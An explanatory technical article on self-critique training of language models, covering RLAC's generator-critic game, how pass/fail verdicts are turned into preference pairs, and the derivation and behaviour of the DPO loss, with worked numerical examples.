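# Training a generator on pass/fail verdicts with preference optimisation in self-critique training

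## The generator, the critic and the pass/fail verdict

Self-critique training methods improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes outputs, a critic looks for faults in them, and a checker gives each one a pass or a fail. A training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that passed. Researchers mostly use these methods where a machine can determine whether an output is right, as with the final answer to a mathematics problem or the behaviour of a program. More recently, they have tried them on biographies and other free text, where one output can contain many separate errors. Researchers disagree about how to use a single pass or fail to change the model.

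### Outputs, probabilities and updates

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). For example, if the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The product shrinks quickly as outputs get longer, and for 200 tokens at 0.9 each it is less than one in a billion. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

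To sample an output, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. Two samples for the same prompt usually differ, and one may be right and the other wrong. The pass rate is the share of a prompt's outputs that pass.

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, several billion numbers in most of the experiments that follow. An update computes a loss, a number that is high when those probabilities are far from the method's target, and shifts the parameters slightly to lower it. All outputs share the same parameters, and their probabilities must sum to one. Raising the probability of one output therefore lowers the probability of others, and the loss does not fully determine which ones.

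### Who finds the fault and who rules on it

The generator is the language model being trained. The critic is a model, sometimes the generator itself, that proposes a specific fault or test. The validator returns the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The simplest arrangement needs no critic, because the validator checks the output directly. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers. Their validator was Math-Verify, a program that compares the model's final answer with the reference answer and treats 2/4 and 0.5 as equal. They removed questions that ask for a proof, because comparing final answers cannot check a proof, and multiple-choice questions, because a model can pick an option without useful reasoning. A critic can also be added without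 affecting the direct check. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), the verdict comes from running the program, and the critic learns to predict that verdict and name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a syntax error.

Direct checking works well when a single check can decide the verdict. But a biography makes dozens of claims, and a program can receive endlessly many inputs. In these cases, a critic can narrow the search by naming one suspected fault for the validator to check. *RLAC*, a conference paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; first version November 2025), builds its method on this arrangement, and that method is the running example below.

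Some tasks have no external way to check an answer. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, trained a model to recognise sentiment, humour, intentions and preferences in video clips and conversations, without using the human labels in training. In one of their baselines, a frozen copy of the same model judges whether an answer is correct, and its yes or no serves as the verdict. They also reran RLAC with a frozen copy as the validator, because nothing better was available. A model that misreads sarcasm may also approve its own misreadings, and training will then entrench them.

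In their experiments, the frozen judge raised scores on three of four benchmarks but lowered the score for detecting humour from 63.1 to 60.4. Their own method also uses a frozen copy of the model, but asks it narrower questions, such as whether a clip contains a specific piece of evidence for one answer over another. This method improved all four scores. Self-judgement can evidently help, but nothing in the loop would expose an error that the model and its copy share.

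The term "self-critique" does not specify whether the model or an outside check decides which answers are right. *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a single model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, then a critique of the solution, then several corrections. An answer checker outside the model scores the solution and the corrections. The critique's reward is the share of those corrections that reach the right answer, minus a penalty if hand-written rules detect an invented fault.

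### The RLAC game

RLAC stands for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic. Generator and critic start from the same base model and then train against each other.

For a biography, the critic reads the numbered sentences and returns a reason, the number of the sentence with the clearest factual error, and the false claim in at most eight words. The validator first confirms that the sentence makes that claim, so that the critic cannot score by inventing errors. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia, using a component of FactScore, a tool that verifies facts one at a time. In one example, the generator wrote eight sentences about the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. Before training, the critic chose the opening sentence, and its reason did little more than deny it. After training, it chose the sentence that placed a Friday prayer led by Wadud in a major American mosque, and its reason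 was that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

To test a program, the critic writes one input but not the expected result. The validator gets the expected result by running the input through a reference solution, then compares it with the output of the generator's program. In one task, the generator had to write a function to manage a drawing canvas, a grid of zeros and ones. Its code for resizing erased the drawing and returned a blank grid of the new size. The untrained critic proposed resizing an empty canvas, which the code handles correctly. The trained critic proposed enlarging a two-by-two canvas of filled pixels to three by three, which exposes the error.

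Even this verdict depends on the reference solution. The task specifies only that the new area be filled with empty pixels, so the reader has to assume that the old pixels are kept. The dataset contained no reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues generated them with a language model and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests.

If the validator confirms the failure, the critic scores 1 and the generator 0. If the output passes the check, or the critic's claim is invalid, the scores are reversed. One player's gain is therefore always the other's loss, which isn't true of all generator–critic games. In *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026), a verifier chooses whether to intervene and the generator chooses whether to revise. Both earn rewards tied to the correctness of the finished output, so both can score well at once.

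### Why the worst criterion is enough

The scoring rule follows from a definition of correctness. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the output, and *c* for one criterion, such as "the claim about the birth year is true" or "the function handles an empty list". Let *R*(*x*, *y*, *c*) be 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Wu and colleagues count an output as correct only if it meets every criterion in the set *C*(*x*) that applies to the prompt. Since each *R* is either 0 or 1, their product equals the smallest of them:

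$$\prod_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c) \;=\; \min_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c)$$

Both sides are 0 if any criterion fails and 1 if every criterion passes. Anyone who knew which criterion an output did worst on could therefore check only that one, because if it passes, the others do too.

Nobody knows the worst criterion in advance, and finding it by search would mean checking them all. RLAC hands the search to the critic. With π for the generator and κ for the critic, the objective becomes

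$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\kappa}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\;\, c \sim \kappa(\cdot \mid x, y)}\big[\,R(x,y,c)\,\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over prompts, outputs that the generator samples, and criteria that the critic samples after reading each output. The critic's objective is to minimise the average verdict, while the generator's is to maximise it against the critic that lowers it most.

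Using a critic greatly reduces the amount of checking. Wu and colleagues count about 30 separate facts in an eight-sentence biography, so checking them all takes about 30 lookups per output, whereas their critic proposes four claims. The comparison hardly makes sense for programs, because no one can run every possible test.

The two objectives are equivalent only if the critic finds a failing criterion whenever one exists, and a real critic will miss some. Suppose that the validator makes no mistakes, that 20 per cent of outputs are flawless, and that the critic finds a genuine fault in half of the flawed ones. Then 20 per cent of outputs pass on merit and another 40 per cent pass because the critic missed the fault, for a pass rate of 60 per cent. As long as the validator is accurate, an imperfect critic can only raise the pass rate above the true share of flawless outputs. A rising pass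 rate may therefore mean that the generator has improved or that the critic is missing a larger share of faults.

The critic's skill also changes what the generator learns. If the critic picked one of a biography's 30 claims at random, the average verdict would equal the share of true claims, which is 29/30 for a biography with one error and 20/30 for one with ten. With a perfect critic, the verdict would be 0 for both. In practice, RLAC lies somewhere between the two, and its position changes as the critic learns.

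A verdict of 1 means different things in different systems. A 1 from Math-Verify means that the final answer matched, whereas a 1 from RLAC means that the output passed the particular check the critic chose.

In practice, the generator and critic take turns. The generator writes several outputs for each prompt, ten for a biography and eight for a program. The critic and validator produce verdicts on them, and the algorithm updates the generator and then, optionally, the critic.

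### The reference model and the age of the samples

Training only for good verdicts can damage the generator in ways the validator does not measure, for instance by making its prose worse. The usual safeguard is a reference model, a fixed copy of the generator used to measure how much it has changed. The change for a single output is given by the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the generator to its probability under the reference model. It is zero if the probability has not changed and positive if the output has become more likely.

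KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, extends this to the whole model. It is the average log-ratio over outputs that the generator itself samples:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

For example, a prompt might have only two possible outputs, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. If training moves the generator's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, its divergence from the reference model is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly.

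Many methods multiply this quantity by a coefficient, β, and subtract the result from the reward. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the generator closer to its starting point and leaves it less free to pursue reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as reducing the model's reward for making outputs likely when the reference model gives them low probability. The generator cannot learn to produce an output to which the reference model gives zero probability, however good its verdict would be.

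"Distance from the reference model" can mean distance from the original model or from a recent copy of the generator. Bao and colleagues freeze the model from before reinforcement learning and measure against it throughout. RLAC replaces its reference model with a newer copy of the generator in every round, so its loss measures only how far the generator has moved since that copy.

Methods also differ in how old their samples are. Lanchantin and colleagues use one copy of the generator to produce outputs and another to receive updates, and they synchronise the two every *s* updates. In offline training the copies never synchronise after the start, so every output comes from the model as it was before training. In online training *s* is 1, so each update uses outputs from the latest version of the generator. Semi-online training uses values in between, and the experiments tested 5, 10 and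 100. A larger *s* is convenient because many machines can generate outputs in parallel without waiting for the next update.

Because of the gap, the outputs and any criticism of them reflect an earlier version of the model. Bao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to criticise solutions over three rounds, then tested each round's model on every round's solutions. The third-round model reached a critique accuracy of 32.5 per cent on second-round solutions but 24.8 per cent on its own solutions. They attribute the drop to training on critiques of stale outputs. That is probably part of the reason, but the first-round model also did worse on third-round solutions (19.6 per cent) than on its own (25.1 per cent), so the later solutions may also have been harder to criticise.

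### Two uses for a verdict

One option is to turn the validator's verdicts into preference pairs, each made of a preferred output that passed and another that failed for the same prompt. Training then raises the log-ratio of the preferred output relative to that of the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the standard loss for this, and RLAC uses it. The alternative is reinforcement learning with the verdict, 1 or 0, as the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice, samples a group of outputs for a prompt and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how its verdict compares with the group's average.

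The choice between DPO on preference pairs and GRPO on rewards is separate from the rest of the loop. Wu and colleagues chose DPO for its simplicity and stability and note that GRPO could replace it, and Ong and colleagues used GRPO when they reran the method. DPO has the advantage that it can learn from outputs of any origin, including old ones and those of other models. GRPO optimises the pass rate directly, though noisily, whereas DPO, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, has no theoretical guarantee of how much a lower loss raises the expected reward.

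## How verdicts become preferred and dispreferred outputs

The rules for turning verdicts into preference pairs determine which prompts contribute to training, and they discard some of the information in the verdicts.

### From eight verdicts to one pair

For each prompt, the generator samples *K* outputs and the validator returns a verdict on each. The software puts the passes in one pool and the fails in another. It then draws one output from each pool and stores the two with the prompt, marking the pass as preferred and the fail as dispreferred.

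Suppose the prompt asks for the smallest prime number above 90 and *K* is 8. Three outputs end with the right answer, 97. The other five end with 91 or 93, which are divisible by 7 and 3 respectively. Each of the three passes can be paired with each of the five fails, giving 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. Eight outputs could form 28 pairs in all, but the other 13 contain two passes or two fails, so the verdicts give no reason to prefer either output.

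For mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues pair a randomly chosen pass with a randomly chosen fail. For open-ended requests, a reward model gives each output a numerical score, and they pair the highest-scoring output with the lowest-scoring one. This second method doesn't work with binary verdicts, since every pass has the same score.

### Prompts that yield no pair

If all *K* outputs pass, or all fail, one pool is empty and the prompt yields no pair. For a prompt with pass rate *p* and independent samples, the chance that all outputs pass is *p*<sup>*K*</sup>, and the chance that all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The probability of getting at least one pair is therefore

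$$P(\text{pair}) \;=\; 1 - p^{K} - (1-p)^{K}$$

If each output passes with probability *p* = 0.1 and the generator samples *K* = 8 outputs for a prompt, the chance that all eight fail is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.43, and the chance that all eight pass is negligible. The prompt therefore yields a pair of one passing and one failing output with probability of about 0.57. This probability is the same for *p* and 1 − *p*, so a prompt that the generator gets right nine times in ten is just as likely to yield no pair.

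| Pass rate | Chance of a pair, 8 samples | Chance of a pair, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

Training therefore concentrates on prompts that the generator sometimes gets right. Losing the very easy prompts does little harm, but the generator has the most room to improve on the very hard ones, so losing those is more of a problem. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, the generator needs 69 samples to have a one-half chance of producing a pair.

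In the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, roughly half of the mathematics prompts dropped out of each batch, so they used twice as many when mixing mathematics with open-ended requests. Before training, their model solved about 34 per cent of held-out problems from the same dataset. If every problem had that pass rate, fewer than 4 per cent would fail to yield a pair from eight samples, so a large part of the dataset must consist of problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. The model's choice of tokens also became much less varied during training, which makes unanimous verdicts more likely.

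Switching to GRPO does not recover these prompts. If all the verdicts agree, each one equals the group's average and the update is zero.

In RLAC, the pass rate also depends on the critic. Wu and colleagues report that their eight-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies with about twelve false facts each before training and three afterwards. A perfect critic would have found a fault in nearly all of them, both before and after training, so almost every prompt would have produced ten fails and no pair. On a task this hard, RLAC gets its pairs only because the critic misses faults in some outputs.

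### One pair or every combination

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used more of the samples in *V-STaR*, an early method that drew pairs from all combinations of right and wrong solutions to a problem. They sampled 16 solutions per problem in each of three rounds and kept those from earlier rounds. A problem with 24 right and 24 wrong solutions would offer 576 pairs.

However, these pairs were used to train a second model, which Hosseini and colleagues call a verifier, to rank candidate solutions at test time. The generator learned only by imitating correct solutions. The verdicts used for training came from matching final answers and running test cases, not from the verifier.

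They also checked whether the ranking model could write solutions itself. On school-level mathematics problems, its ranking improved markedly within 2,000 updates, but its own solutions began to worsen after a small number of updates. A model can learn to rank pairs without becoming a better generator because ranking only requires it to give right solutions a higher probability than wrong ones, while writing well requires right solutions to be likely in absolute terms. Still, Lanchantin and colleagues showed on mathematics that pairs of this kind can train a generator.

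Lanchantin and colleagues also tried the all-combinations rule on the generator. Their variant, GroupDPO, averages the DPO loss over every pass–fail pair for a prompt, all 15 in the example above. It performed about as well as using a single random pair.

This is unsurprising because a random draw is equally likely to pick any of the 15 pairs, so the expected loss of one random pair equals the average that GroupDPO computes. Using all the pairs reduces the noise from the draw, but they contain the same eight outputs and verdicts. If the losses were summed instead of averaged, a prompt with four passes out of eight would count 16 times and a prompt with one pass only seven times, which would shift training further towards prompts of medium difficulty.

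### Choosing pairs by their contents

The software can select pairs instead of drawing them at random if it has more information than one verdict per output. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does this for the part of a hospital discharge report that describes the patient's stay. Its method, VERI-DPO, samples eight summaries per prompt and splits each into claims. A model compares each claim with the patient's records and labels it Supported, Not Supported if the records contradict it, or Not Addressed if they do not settle the matter.

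Each summary receives a score based on these labels:

$$U \;=\; n_{S} - 3\,n_{N} - 0.5\,n_{A} + 0.25\min(n, 12) - \text{penalties}$$

Here *n<sub>S</sub>*, *n<sub>N</sub>* and *n<sub>A</sub>* are the numbers of claims with the three labels, and *n* is their total. The penalties are for repetition and templated filler. For example, a summary with 17 supported claims and one that the records do not address scores 17 − 0.5 + 3 = 19.5. A summary with 12 supported claims, five contradicted and one not addressed scores 12 − 15 − 0.5 + 3 = −0.5.

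VERI-DPO keeps a pair only if it meets four conditions:

- The scores differ by at least 2.
- The numbers of claims differ by at most six.
- The preferred summary has at most two claims labelled Not Supported, and at most one high-confidence label of that kind.
- The dispreferred summary has at least one high-confidence Not Supported label.

From 2,160 prompts, Liu and colleagues obtained 1,513 pairs. The preferred summaries averaged 0.5 apparent contradictions and the dispreferred ones 4.8. They wanted a wide gap because the contradiction labels are unreliable, with only about 29 per cent of the high-confidence contradictions in their audit being genuine. One such label is weak evidence that a summary is worse than another, but a difference of four is considerably stronger evidence.

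A rule that only counts errors would favour short, vague summaries, because a summary with few claims has few opportunities for error. The condition on the number of claims addresses this problem.

To see which parts of the method mattered, Liu and colleagues trained further models on pairs from the same prompts, with three random seeds for each version. GPT-4o, acting as a separate judge, found that the records contradicted 7.4 per cent of claims with the full method and 10.2 per cent with randomly chosen and randomly ordered pairs. Removing the controls on length and repetition widened the gap in apparent contradictions within pairs, but the resulting model did worse, with 8.6 per cent of claims contradicted and about five times as much repetition. Removing the limits on individual contradiction labels made no clear difference (7.1 per cent). The test set covered only 20 patients, but the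 increase in repetition is large and a good reason not to choose pairs by the number of errors alone.

Plain pass/fail pairs also have a length problem. Early in Lanchantin and colleagues' training on mathematics, the model's shorter outputs were more likely to be right, so the preferred output tended to be the shorter one. In some runs, the model's outputs became extremely short and its accuracy fell. The researchers suspect that the split between very short and very long outputs was a major cause. To fix this, they regularly updated the reference model rather than matching the lengths of the outputs in each pair.

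*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects preference pairs without verdicts. One model writes a question and a hint, and the generator answers the question once with the hint and once without it. The answer written with the hint automatically becomes the preferred output. During training, the generator sees only the question, so it has to learn to answer as if it had the hint.

To decide which pairs to keep, Huang and colleagues measure how far the hint lowers the probability of the unassisted answer. For a question *q*, a hint *h* and an unassisted answer with tokens *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>T</sub>*, the measure is

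$$\delta \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

where *a*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> stands for the tokens before position *t*. If the hint changes nothing, δ is zero. They keep the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, on the grounds that obvious differences teach the generator little and that answers far from its usual output can destabilise training. They also discard a pair if the preferred answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the other, or if it is highly repetitive.

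VERI-DPO thus selects pairs with a wide gap and *G-Zero* selects pairs with a narrow one, but the gaps measure different things. In VERI-DPO, the gap is an estimated difference in quality, so a wide one makes it more likely that the preferred summary is better. The gap in *G-Zero* is a shift in the generator's probabilities, and a wide one may only mean that the hint revealed the answer. If the gap is very narrow, however, the hint had almost no effect, and there is little reason to think that it improved the answer. Huang and colleagues accept that these pairs add some noise.

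The paper's own comparison only weakly supports the filter. One base model averaged 33.95 across the benchmarks before training. One round of training raised this to 34.96 with the half of the pairs that had the lowest δ, 34.65 with all the pairs, and 34.04 with the half that had the highest δ. Training on the high-δ pairs alone seems to help little, but removing them gained only 0.31 points over using all the pairs.

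### Information lost in pairing

A preference pair records only that one output passed and another failed, so it loses the pass rate. If one pair is sampled at random per prompt, a prompt with one pass in eight outputs and a prompt with seven passes in eight each contribute one pair. The single pass on the first prompt is a rare success that the generator should learn to repeat, while the single fail on the second is an occasional lapse. Pairing every pass with every fail does not help, because both prompts then give seven pairs. GRPO preserves the difference because it compares each output with the group's average. The single pass scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 above that average, while each of the seven passes scores only 1 − 7/8 = 0.125 above it.

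The preference pair also does not record how much better one output is than the other. A program that mishandles one unusual input receives a 0, as does a program that does not run at all, and either can become the dispreferred output.

In RLAC, the two verdicts may not even concern the same criterion, because the critic chooses one for each output. Suppose that the generator writes two biographies of the same scientist:

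| | False claims | Claim the critic chooses | Verdict | Place in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography A | 1 | a wrong year of birth | 0 | dispreferred |
| Biography B | 4 | a correct statement about her doctorate | 1 | preferred |

The validator's verdicts are correct, since the year is wrong and the statement about the doctorate is true. But the pair still trains the generator to favour the biography with four errors over the biography with one.

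How often a pair prefers the worse output depends on how much more often the critic finds faults in bad outputs than in good ones. Suppose it finds a fault in the better biography, A, half of the time and in the worse one, B, 80 per cent of the time. Then A passes and B fails with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while A fails and B passes with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In the remaining cases the verdicts agree and the two biographies cannot form a pair. One pair in five therefore prefers the worse biography. If the critic were equally likely to find a fault in either biography, half of the pairs would.

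Over many pairs, the preferences favour better biographies as long as the critic finds faults more often in the worse ones. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this can be enough. With their larger model and eight-sentence biographies, 88.9 per cent of facts were true after RLAC training. A rival method that checked every claim reached 86.7 per cent and used more than five times as many lookups. RLAC's pairs contain less information about each biography, but its accuracy on this task was no lower.

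For programs, a partial remedy would be to run each of the critic's tests on all eight, so that the same tests apply to both programs in a pair. This would take 64 runs per prompt instead of the eight RLAC needs. That may be practical if the programs run quickly. The remedy does not work for biographies, because a claim in one may not appear in another.

### Pairs for training the critic

The critic can learn from pairs in the same way. Wu and colleagues have it propose several criteria for the same output, such as two tests for a program. A criterion is preferred if the validator confirms that it identifies a fault, and dispreferred if the output satisfies it or if it is invalid. For the faulty canvas program, the test that enlarges a filled canvas would be preferred to the test that resizes an empty one. DPO then updates the critic relative to a reference copy.

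Both members of such a pair concern the same output, so the critic's pairs avoid the mismatch between biographies A and B. However, they become rarer as the generator improves, and can run out. If 40 per cent of the critic's tests expose a fault in a given program, two tests yield a pair with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A flawless program never yields one, because it has no fault for the validator to confirm. The pairs also don't reflect how serious a fault is. A wrong month of birth counts as much as an invented criminal conviction, so the critic has no incentive to look for the more serious fault.

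This conversion requires a validator that can confirm the criticism, and no such validator exists for some kinds of criticism. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to advise coding agents, which are models that repair software by running commands and editing files over many steps. The critic reads the agent's work every few steps and gives general guidance, such as telling the agent to stop repeating a failed command. No test can check such advice directly, so the researchers used another language model as the judge.

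The critic had already learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. In a sample taken after that stage, 29 per cent of the critic's critiques were both correct and specific, compared with 67 per cent for the larger model. More than half of the critic's were broadly correct but too vague.

To build pairs that target this weakness, Gandhi and colleagues sampled ten critiques at each checkpoint in the agent's work. The judge selected the best and the worst based on whether the guidance was correct and clear. The researchers kept the pair only if the best critique met both standards and the worst failed at least one. This removed pairs in which even the best critique was poor, as well as pairs in which both critiques were good.

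Training on these pairs raised all six tested agents' resolution rates on software issues by 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points over imitation alone. Two of the agents gained 0.6 points, which is three issues out of 500. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge, so the pairs may partly reflect that model's bias towards certain styles of advice. Hidden tests determine whether an agent has resolved an issue, so this bias does not affect the scoring. Gandhi and colleagues did not compare filtered with unfiltered pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the filter.

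## The preference loss and its reference model

A preference pair records which of two outputs to favour, and DPO's loss determines how far to change the generator's probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the loss for choices that people had made between outputs. At the time, developers usually trained a reward model, a second network that scores outputs, to agree with people's choices, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the generator's scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss on pairs, which can come from a validator instead of people.

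### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from the objective of the reinforcement learning stage, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) can be any number, including a verdict of 1 or 0. For a given prompt, rearranging the terms turns the objective into

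$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}), \qquad \text{where} \quad \pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The first term does not depend on the generator. The second is never positive and is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the best possible generator. Each output's probability under π\* is its reference probability times exp(*r*/β), divided by *Z*(*x*), the sum of these products over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one.

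If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, each passing output gains a factor of *e*<sup>1/β</sup> and each failing one a factor of 1. If 10 per cent of the reference model's outputs pass, then with β = 1 the factor is 2.7 and 23 per cent of π\*'s outputs pass. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000 and 99.96 per cent pass. A modest reward can therefore move π\* far from the reference model when β is small. On the hardest prompts, however, most outputs may still fail. If one reference output in a million passes, the pass rate of π\* at β = 0.1 is only about 2 per cent.

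The next step is to solve for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) \;=\; \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;+\; \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is β times the output's log-ratio. Any generator is therefore optimal for some reward, which we can compute from its log-ratios, up to a constant for each prompt. This explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

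The obstacle is *Z*(*x*), a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10<sup>1000</sup> outputs of 200 tokens, so nobody can compute it. But *Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt. For two outputs to the same prompt it is the same number, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Write *y<sub>w</sub>* for the preferred output, *y<sub>l</sub>* for the dispreferred one, and *m* for the margin, the first log-ratio minus the second:

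$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) \;=\; \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right] \;=\; \beta m$$

The Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952, depends only on the difference between two options' rewards. It gives the probability that option 1 beats option 2 as σ(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

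Rafailov and colleagues put the generator under training in the place of π\*. The probability it implies for an observed preference is then σ(β*m*), and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

If training starts from the reference model, every margin is zero at first, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

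### How well verdicts fit the Bradley–Terry model

Although a validator checks outputs one at a time instead of comparing them, the resulting pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly if each output has its own fixed chance of passing and the checks are independent. Let the chances for two outputs be *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>. Among the pairs they form, the share in which the first output is preferred is

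$$\frac{q_1(1-q_2)}{q_1(1-q_2) + q_2(1-q_1)} \;=\; \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \log\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}\right)$$

The implied reward is the log-odds of passing. In RLAC, the randomness in whether an output passes comes from the critic's choice of criterion. Biographies A and B from the earlier example pass with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, so their log-odds are 0 and −1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss on these two outputs is lowest at a margin of 13.9, where the odds of A over B are about a million times those under the reference model.

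Math-Verify, by contrast, always returns the same verdict on the same answer, so the log-odds are infinite and no finite margin minimises the loss. The next section describes the failures this leads to.

### What one update does

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. For a single pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;=\; -\,\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

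The two terms in the brackets push the preferred output's probability up and the dispreferred output's probability down. The weight in front sets the size of the push. Its second factor, σ(−β*m*), is the probability of the wrong order under the generator's implied rewards, so pairs that the generator still misorders count for more.

Suppose that β is 0.1, the preferred output has a log-ratio of +2 and the dispreferred one has a log-ratio of −1. The preferred output is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the dispreferred one about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 2 − (−1) = 3, so β*m* is 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. The weight is 0.1 × σ(−0.3) = 0.1 × 0.426, or about 0.043. It was 0.05 at the start, so these large changes in probability have reduced it by only 15 per cent.

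| Margin | Loss at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.31 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

The weight starts at β/2 and falls to β/4 when the margin reaches (log 3)/β, which is about 11 for β = 0.1 and 2.2 for β = 0.5. A larger β therefore gives a stronger push at first, but the push fades much sooner, and this early fading keeps the generator near the reference model.

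Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight, so that every pair counted equally, however well the generator already ordered it. They found that this could cause the model to degenerate.

"Misordered" here always means misordered relative to the reference model. In the example, the log-probabilities under the reference model might have been −60 for the preferred output and −50 for the other. Under the model being trained, they are now −58 and −51. The pair has a positive margin and counts as correctly ordered, even though the other output is still about 1,100 times as likely as the preferred one.

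### What the reference model restrains

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss, through the reference model. This is accurate at the exact optimum with enough data, but the loss does not measure KL divergence during training. KL divergence is an average over everything the generator might write, whereas the loss for each pair depends only on the difference between the two outputs' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 and −8 give the same margin, loss and weight as +2 and −1, even though in the first case both outputs have become much less likely than under the reference model.

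The lost probability has to go somewhere. Consider a prompt with three possible outputs, A, B and C, of which only A passes, and suppose that the training data contain the pair A over B but never C:

| | A | B | C | Margin of A over B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Generator 1 | 0.762 | 0.038 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Generator 2 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 3 | 1.20 |

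Both generators have a loss of 0.55. The first has nearly doubled its pass rate, while the second has lost three-quarters of its pass rate and moved three times as far from the reference model. The DPO loss does not distinguish them until someone samples C and adds it to the data. This is one way to understand why, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

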